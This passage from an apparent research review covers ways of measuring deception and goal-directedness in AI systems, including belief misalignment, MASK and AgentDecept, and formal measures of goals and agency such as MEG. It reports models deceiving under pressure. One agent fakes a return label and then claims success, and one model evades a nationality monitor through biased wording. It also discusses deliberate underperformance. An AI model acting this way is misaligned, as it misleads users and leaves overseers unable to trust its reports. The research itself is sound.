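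The two measures that track the listener, belief misalignment and deceptive regret, matched human ratings best. This is decent evidence that people care about how far someone was misled as well as how many false things they heard. The order of these two is less certain because, with 60 dialogues, their uncertainty ranges overlap, at roughly 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret.

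The experiment also couldn't reveal the main weakness of belief misalignment, which is that it counts honest mistakes as deception. The speakers had access to the facts, so they would rarely have made honest mistakes.

Which task looks most deceptive depends on the measure. Charity has the highest belief misalignment (0.512), but the second-lowest deception count (0.170) and the lowest deception rating and falsehood count. The charity worker apparently misled people with few false statements. Bargaining has the most falsehoods and the least belief misalignment. The company behind a fundraising chatbot could report its low falsehood count while a critic reported its high belief misalignment, and both figures would be correct.

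The paper's summary seems to mix two measures. It reports that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default, and that models trained on human feedback still deceive "at a rate of 43%". Averaged over the four tasks in the table, the deception count is 0.263 and belief misalignment is 0.426. If the two figures come from those averages, they measure different quantities, and the 43% is not a rate.

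Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house-showing task, penalising it whenever the buyer's beliefs moved away from the truth. The trained model's belief misalignment was 0.11, 77.6% lower than that of the developer's standard instruction-tuned version (0.49) and 74% lower than that of the untuned model they started from (0.42).

The model improved on the measure it was trained to optimize, which shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence about deception. The correlation of 0.788 came from dialogues by models that had not been trained against the measure. A trained model could learn to influence the estimate of the buyer's beliefs without becoming more honest, and the main results don't include new human ratings that would rule this out. The model also got worse at its task, with a reward of 0.40 compared with 0.52 for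 the untuned model. Ordinary training on a filtered set of dialogues reduced belief misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept the reward at 0.52. Instructing a model to be truthful worked less well than training, since a larger Llama model with that instruction had a belief misalignment of 0.75, the worst in the comparison.

### Why examples of deception are hard to label

The human ratings measured how deceptive a dialogue seemed, but not whether the model was being strategic. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, and that without such examples nobody can tell whether a deception detector works. They describe three problems.

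A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff, however, is strategic because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

Many cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model might have been hiding its reasons or just repeating a pattern that training had rewarded.

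One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a lie surrounded by stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. Under MASK's rules, this response counts as dishonest, though the model seems to have been writing fiction.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to come up in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real software. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever wrote a MASK prompt, "AI safety researcher" was among its most common answers. They admit that such questions might make a model suspicious.

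MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, which assumes that the pressure doesn't change its beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, and they found it hard to get it to admit otherwise. The effect disappeared when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

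### Tests with changed scenarios

As a remedy, Smith and colleagues propose changing the scenario to see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. If it adapts to what the owner seems to believe, there is a stronger case that the whining is strategic.

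Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing the evidence it has about the listener. They can also tell the model that it can stop role-playing. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini this, it almost always dropped the character from the MASK scenario and identified itself correctly, but it was much less likely to give up the Qwen identity. The test therefore distinguished two situations that MASK would score the same way.

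Shkolnikov suggests a similar comparison for a simulated trader, who can protect its gains by falsely denying a trade but gains nothing by falsely admitting to one. A model that favours both falsehoods equally is just inaccurate. If it favours only the profitable one, the advantage of misleading someone is probably affecting its choice. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that should explain it. The experiments also gave direct evidence that what the listener knows can change a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

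Shkolnikov lists three other mistakes in reading such experiments:

- A model that reveals a "secret number" may have settled on the number only when someone asked for it.
- A model that strongly favours the truth can still give a false answer, because software usually picks each word partly at random.
- A model may be following a deceptive strategy that its prompt or training data supplied.

The last point matters less than Shkolnikov suggests. People also learn to lie from others, and we still call them liars. Someone relying on an AI system has more reason to care whether it tailors its falsehoods to what that person knows than where it learned to do so.

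Changed scenarios have a more serious limit, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers usually find out what a model believes by questioning it, but a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie in its answers. Researchers then have to infer its belief from other situations, and they can't be sure that the belief stays the same from one situation to another. The tests also help only if the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

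Researchers could rely instead on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead someone, the label is fairly clear. But this method would count a deceptive answer as honest if the model didn't write down its plan, and future models may be able to plan without writing.

### What AI companies report

Companies have to report something while these problems remain unsolved, and several use MASK. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, lied in 26.6% of situations, which gave it an honesty score of 73.4%. Ren and colleagues also report that no model gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time. The same responses can therefore receive a score of 73% or one below 50%, depending on whether evasive answers count as honest.

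Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the share of explicitly honest answers and a version that excludes cases where the model's knowledge is unclear. It calls the property "epistemic integrity", a new name for an existing measure. Meta's model scored about 45%, similar to most of the other models tested, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. Neither figure is comparable with the 73.4%.

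xAI went further and made MASK a condition for release. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covers malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, it requires a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted by ailabwatch in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. This limit is lenient. If the rate means the share of lies, eight of the ten models that Ren and colleagues list would pass. Only DeepSeek-V3, at 53.5%, and xAI's own Grok 2, at 63%, would fail.

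Even so, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, explaining that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the rule had no such exception. New York's law on hiring software similarly let employers avoid its requirements.

The post also objects, mostly correctly, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. In many MASK situations the model says something false because the person instructing it wants it to, whereas the worry about loss of control is that a model will deceive the people in charge of it. A good MASK score is therefore weak evidence that a model won't deceive them, though a model that lies whenever it is under pressure is still worrying.

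xAI's later documents use other measures. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists a test called MASK-Rectified, a name that suggests a changed version of the benchmark. It also reports results from FalseClaimBench, an internal test of whether a coding agent truthfully reports the work it has done. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, against 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 38% for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also lists MASK-Rectified, and xAI corrected its MASK result five days after publishing the card. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, now treats harmful manipulation as a risk domain of its own, next to loss of control.

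*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test that allows a direct comparison of recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave AI agents 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox, and put them under pressure with obstacles like faulty tools or conflicting instructions. A language model then compared each agent's report with a record of what the agent had seen and done. A report counted as deceptive if it materially misled the user through a false claim, an omission or evasive wording, but an honest report of failure did not.

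In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the label. It got a higher task-completion score than an agent that admitted the problem.

| Model | Company | Runs with a verdict | Deceptive | Rate | Rate if every undecided run were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
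| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 472 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 405 | 7 | 1.7% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 466 | 59 | 12.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 414 | 62 | 15.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 468 | 77 | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 459 | 114 | 24.8% | 27.7% |

The last column shows the worst case that follows from the published counts. Claude Opus 5 still leads, but GPT-6 Astra's position is less secure because the judge reached no verdict on 72 of its runs. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have favoured itself.

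AgentDecept and FalseClaimBench both compare an agent's report with what happened, but their figures aren't comparable. FalseClaimBench gives credit only for entirely true reports, while AgentDecept counts only material deception. A careless agent could therefore do badly on FalseClaimBench and well on AgentDecept.

Measured deception rates can vary widely between benchmarks even when the same judge scores all of them. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of Qwen on three benchmarks, with the same neutral instructions and the same automatic judge. The judge flagged 0% of Qwen's answers as deceptive on one benchmark, 27% on MASK and 47% on the third. GLM-4.7-Flash had a higher rate than Qwen on the third benchmark (57%) but a slightly lower rate on MASK (22%).

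A model's honesty under pressure may also reveal little about how well it can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK honesty scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high but won about as often as the average model. The paper presents this comparison as exploratory and does not claim that MASK predicts success in the game.

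A company could therefore choose a flattering benchmark after seeing its results, as in fairness hacking, but this evidence doesn't show that any company has. The closest case is xAI, which committed to a measure, released a model that failed it, and later reported an internal test on which its own model came first. xAI could have had an innocent reason for reporting that test, since programmers care more about whether a coding agent reports its work truthfully than about whether it will lie in a press statement.

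## Formal definitions of goal-directedness

Strategic deception serves some purpose, so anyone who suspects a system of it also has to ask what the system is trying to achieve. Researchers have proposed several ways to answer this by measuring the system's behavior. The most developed one starts from an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

### Predicting by attributing goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. To use this strategy, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from physics, as a cook does when leaving a pot on the burner, and from design, as someone does when looking at an alarm clock to see when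 it will ring. The intentional strategy works on people almost all the time, and on chess computers it narrows a long list of legal moves to the few reasonable ones.

Dennett's intentional strategy predicts a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He requires that attributing a goal give us predictions we didn't already have. This condition is his answer to the objection that the strategy works on everything, since even a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. He replied that the lectern doesn't qualify because we already knew it would stay put and made up a desire to match. In his view, people may choose whether to use the strategy, but whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective".

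### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse knows which end and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a causal model. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the position and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
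2. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
3. List the policies that the goal would lead us to expect. (A policy gives the probability of each move in each situation.) A clumsy mouse can want cheese too, so the list covers every level of success. For each level, it includes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of this randomness.
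4. Find the policy on the list that best predicts the mouse. The test is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the move the mouse made.
5. Subtract the result for a prediction made at random.

In symbols,

MEG = max over π of E[log π(D | S) − log(1/n)],

where S is the cheese's position, D is the mouse's move, π is a policy on the list, and n is the number of possible moves. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

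With a single decision, every policy on the list has the form

P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The parameter β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. If β is ln 2, the predicted probability of moving toward the cheese is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behavior. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform random prediction gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two moves.

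MEG measures the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. If the mouse moves toward the cheese in eight trials out of ten, those moves are about 7 times as probable if it pursues cheese with β = ln 2 as if it moves at random. If it moves toward the cheese in all ten, those moves are 1,024 times as probable if it pursues cheese perfectly as if it moves at random.

The score depends on the candidate goal as well as on the mouse:

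| | Get the cheese | Avoid the cheese | Move left | Best-fitting goal of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always moves toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 80% mouse scores 0 for "move left" because the cheese is on the left half the time, so the mouse goes left equally often. It scores 0.19 for "avoid the cheese" because the list in step 3 includes policies that do worse than chance. A mouse that wants to avoid cheese and is terrible at it behaves just like one that wants cheese and is fairly good at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's results are to be an accident, whether good or bad. They also offer a correction that adds a minus sign for any policy that does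 worse than chance, which would change the 0.19 to −0.19.

### Proofs and small experiments

MacDermott and colleagues wanted MEG to have three properties, and proved that it does:

- **Units don't matter.** Multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. An earlier technique that fixes β at 1 lacks this property. It predicts that a mouse will go toward cheese worth 1 point with probability 0.88 and toward cheese worth 2 points with probability 0.98, so a mouse that never misses looks more goal-directed when the cheese has a bigger number attached.
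- **The score has sensible limits.** It is 0 for a policy that acts completely at random. It reaches its maximum if the policy is the only best one for the goal, or the only worst one.
- **Influence is necessary.** A system scores 0 for any goal that its decisions cannot affect.

They also proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will score at least as high on MEG for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. A researcher therefore doesn't have to wait for a long plan to unfold before finding evidence of it. However, the researcher can't tell from MEG whether tomorrow's state is the system's final goal or only a step towards it.

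The experiments ran on a laptop, in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares called CliffWorld. An agent starts in one corner and tries to reach another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for the reward that defined the task, and then for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find. Some of their results were:

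| Policy | MEG for the task's reward | MEG for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal area of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal area of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random action 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random action 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random action 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores fall as the agent acts more randomly, as they should. A larger goal area also lowers the score for the task's reward, because more policies do well by accident. The best-fitting score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewards only those squares describes its behavior better than the task's reward does. In the top row, the best-fitting score is lower than the score for the task's reward, probably because the network's search can miss the best goal.

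The MEG score drops from 37.8 to 2.4 for an agent that acts optimally nine times in ten, even though such an agent seems strongly goal-directed. MEG assumes that an imperfect agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose a little. This agent makes mistakes at random, even beside the cliff, which is probably why the model fits it badly. Its score is about eleven times as high for a goal learned by the network as for the reward that its designers gave it.

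### Mazes without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested the MEG definition against simple hypothetical cases, as Hedden did with fairness criteria. Some of their cases do not count against it.

For a mouse in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that any agent would count as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. MEG instead gives every such mouse a score of 0, because no move affects whether it gets cheese. They reply that 0 is then also the highest available score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means that none of the behaviour is goal-directed toward cheese.

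They acknowledge that MEG may already handle the example of a stone that wants cheese. A stone has only one possible action, so its maximum MEG score is ln 1 = 0.

Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think MEG's result here depends on how we set up the model, because different moves could lead to different places of equal utility. But the score is 0 either way, since if every policy has the same expected utility, the most random one is the only policy on the list. The score could be higher only if the utility depended on which way the mouse fell in, and that would be a different goal.

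The empty maze does reveal a different weakness. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores 0, though most people would say it wants cheese. MEG depends on what an agent's actions bring about, so it can miss the goals of an agent with false beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score can mean a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals.

### How finely to describe a goal

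MEG's propositions do not resolve Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity, which asks whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, "get the cheese" and "touch something yellow" agree on every outcome and must get the same score. Telling them apart would require an experiment with white cheese at one end and a yellow ball at the other, and that would still leave "eat cheese now" and "keep cheese from the other mice" untested.

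Dennett had a partial reply. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "goal" is hardly about heat. If we let it see whether the occupants are shivering, teach it some geography and enable it to buy fuel, fewer interpretations will fit. Much of the ambiguity about the mouse similarly arises because it makes only one choice between two directions. Richer behaviour would rule out many of the candidate goals, although Dennett conceded that in principle more than one would always remain.

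The last objection concerns agents that affect each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that move at the same time, each observing the other's decision. The causal graph then contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow, and the computation needed to solve the situation as a game grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The example is slightly odd, since mice that move at the same moment cannot react to each other's moves. If they take turns, a graph with a separate variable for each turn has no loop. A researcher can also measure one mouse's goal-directedness while treating the other as part of the maze. But the score would then hold only as long as the other mouse kept behaving the same way, so the objection is serious for AI systems that interact with people and with each other.

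Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. Their premise is right, and Dennett would have agreed with it, but their conclusion is too strong. Once the variables, the environment and the candidate goals are fixed, the 80% mouse scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more carefully that MEG makes the interpretation explicit. MEG can show that behaviour comes close to maximizing some quantity, but not that the quantity is the agent's own goal.

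### Choosing the candidate goals

The researcher still has to choose which candidate goals to test, and that choice can decide the result, just as the choice of fairness metric did for Meding and Hagendorff's health-care model. The mouse that always moves left counts as fully goal-directed or not goal-directed at all, depending on whether the researcher tests for "move left" or "get the cheese".

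This problem is easier to police with MEG than with fairness metrics. Switching fairness metrics can move the verdict in either direction, but when researchers don't know a system's goal, they take the highest MEG score over a set of candidate goals. Adding candidates can't lower that score, so someone who wants a low score will test few goals. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. Its owner could guarantee a score of 0 by testing only goals that the recommender cannot affect.

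At the other extreme, if the candidates include goals about the system's own actions, every policy that never acts randomly gets the maximum score. In the last column of the mouse table, the mouse that always finds the cheese then scores the same as the mouse that always goes left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. They leave a system's own actions out of the candidate goals, and mention a penalty for complicated goals as an alternative. Either rule adds another choice that needs justification.

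Searching for the best-fitting goal also raises the lectern problem again, because the search picks a goal after seeing the behaviour and then scores it on the same behaviour. A developer who picks the fairest of ten models on the test data makes a similar mistake. The natural remedy is to choose the goal in one set of environments and score it in others. MacDermott and colleagues did not do this, and they list among MEG's limitations that a score applies only to the situations in which it was measured. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different parts of the grid.

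### Why a known goal may not be enough

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because the agent's choice also depends on what it believes.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B to get as many good outcomes as possible. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and in training the AI learned that A helps three kinds and B helps two. Two of the five kinds had a particular blood pressure, called level 1. Doctors now want to use the AI on patients who also take a drug that puts everybody at level 1.

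The AI could believe either of two things about these patients:

| | Treatment A helps | Treatment B helps |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both beliefs | 3 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| Everyone at level 1, first belief | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Everyone at level 1, second belief | 2 in 5 | 4 in 5 |

Both beliefs fit every observation from training, because three kinds of patient were never at level 1, so nobody saw how the treatments would work on them there. An AI would prescribe A under one belief and B under the other. Watching the AI for longer in the original setting would not help us tell which belief it holds.

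Bellot and colleagues also give the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action in a new situation. Roughly, this is possible if the situation was already common in the old setting. An agent's behaviour therefore carries some information about what it will do elsewhere. But their proofs assume an AI that has learned the true effects of its actions in training and always chooses what it thinks is best, so an observer can infer less about real systems.

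### Whether a language model tries its best

MEG also has trouble with incompetence, since an agent that tries hard and fails looks much like one that doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

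Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its towers average 16.8 cm and random towers average 15 cm. If full use of its abilities would give 17.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues split the task into parts. They asked each model to work out the height of a single block from as many noisy measurements as it chose to take, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurement errors allow.

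They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each version. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible |
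| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia |
| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights |

Most models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. GPT-4o stacked blocks almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its estimated ability.

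*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, reports that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95%, so the test could not show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also expresses doubt that scheming would require this kind of diligence.

A further problem is that the measure estimates a model's abilities from its observed performance, so a model that holds back as much on the single-block task as on the tower will get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. This assumption is plausible for a lazy model but poor for one that underperforms on purpose, and *GDM paper* suggests using the measure to look for deliberate underperformance.

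The scores had some predictive value beyond the task that produced them, since the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar in a separate test in which a tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models were exceptions. But all of these tests involved blocks, and the four main tasks shared many of their parts. Everitt and colleagues think that establishing the measure's predictive power would take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

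They also measured only how hard a model pursues a goal stated in its instructions, and did not look for goals it might have acquired in training, which are the ones alignment researchers worry about most. Diligence on a short task also does not guarantee persistence on a long one. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

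### Looking for goals inside the model

If behaviour doesn't settle what an agent believes, researchers can try to read its beliefs directly. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this will work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading beliefs from raw weights, but a network's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a particular input, may be easier to interpret.

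Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried using a model's activations to evaluate goal-directedness. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in grids drawn as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to mazes, and the model attempted each of the 300 grids ten times.

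The model chose worse moves in larger and more cluttered grids. Reflecting a grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was not just following fixed tendencies such as moving right.

A useless key did change the model's behavior. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, this gap could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. Tests in plain grids alone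 would have given good evidence for the goal "reach the goal square" without showing that a useless key could draw the model off its path.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to predict what was in each square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The resulting map was about 70% accurate and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. They treated the map as the model's beliefs and found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to it. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal according to the map, so they concluded that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

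This is an attractive answer to the problem of the mouse in the empty maze, but the results give it limited support. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87%, which is odd if the model was acting on the map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method of reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. The 57.9% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly wrong map would account for the same mistakes. The decoded map accounted for 88.4% of mistakes in fairly open grids and 37.4% in mazes. Chance agreement would produce the same pattern, because several directions may lead closer to the goal in an open grid, while usually only one does in a maze.

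Reading a map from the activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to move the agent or the goal on the map, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They regard the causal link between the map and the choices as an open question.

Arghal and colleagues had also planned to test the model in grids where it could see only nearby squares. GPT-OSS-20B did so badly that they left this setting for future work. It ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger OpenAI model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to a lack of similar problems in training. GPT-OSS-20B's steady progress toward a visible goal did not predict how it would behave when it could see only part of the grid.

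## Formal definitions of agency

MEG and similar measures test how well a goal explains the behaviour of a system that somebody has already picked out. Kenton and colleagues wanted a way to tell whether a system contains an agent at all. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

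### The causal test

Their main example is a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right but slips to the other side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would choose left.

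The test distinguishes ordinary variables from mechanisms. Ordinary variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. A variable's mechanism is the rule that produces it from its causes, such as the mouse's habit of choosing or the slipperiness of the ice. If the mouse plays many rounds and an experimenter moves the cheese in only one of them, the mouse has no chance to adapt. It can learn a new habit if the experimenter changes where the cheese usually is.

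The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's habit changes. A change in habit doesn't prove that the mouse cares about the variable for its own sake, since it also adapts to the slipperiness of the ice. There are two further checks:

- The mouse must still adapt when the variable no longer affects anything else. Its position on the ice fails this check, because the mouse would ignore slipperiness if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese.
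- The mouse must stop adapting when its own choice no longer affects anything. Otherwise it isn't adapting for the sake of the result.

Getting the cheese passes both checks, so the method labels it the goal and the mouse's choice a decision.

For a thermostat that switches a heater on below 20°C, the variables are whether the room is cold, the position of the switch, the temperature an hour later, and whether that temperature suits the occupants. The switch's mechanism is the rule "on when cold".

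| Change | The thermostat alone | The thermostat with its designers |
|---|---|---|
| The heater now cools the room | Rule stays "on when cold" | Rule becomes "off when cold" |
| The occupants now want 16°C | Rule still switches at 20°C | Rule switches at 16°C |
| The occupants want 16°C, but the switch is disconnected | No change | No reason to change |
| Verdict | Not an agent | An agent that aims at comfort |

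The first row is an example from Kenton and colleagues. A thermostat won't notice if its heater starts cooling the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in the same way. The finished policy is usually not an agent, because it stays the same when its actions start to have different effects, but the policy and its training process together are an agent.

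This distinction is harder to apply to a language model. Its weights are fixed after training, but if someone tells it halfway through a task that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it will probably stop using the command. This counts as adaptation if its policy is the way it carries out the task, but not if its policy is the fixed function from text to text.

Ryan Carey, who has worked on causal models of incentives, asked in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, but his ideas about them were only half-developed.

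### What the method needs and what it guarantees

The method needs a list of variables, a division of them into ordinary variables and mechanisms, and the results of experiments on both kinds. Given these, Kenton and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies every decision, every goal and which agent each belongs to, under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and goals are causally linked to one another and separate from other agents'.
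2. Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation.
3. Agents always break ties in the same way.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their results.
5. The experimenter can replace any variable's mechanism with any rule.

The theorem starts from a system that already consists of agents pursuing goals, so it shows that the method can find such agents, but it can't show that agency means adaptation. Kenton and colleagues say in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the abstract of the published version, that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract.

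They also show that the method can misidentify agents when the first assumption fails. It counts a robot and a human as one agent if they share a goal, and it can miss an agent that can affect its own payoff only by changing how another agent behaves.

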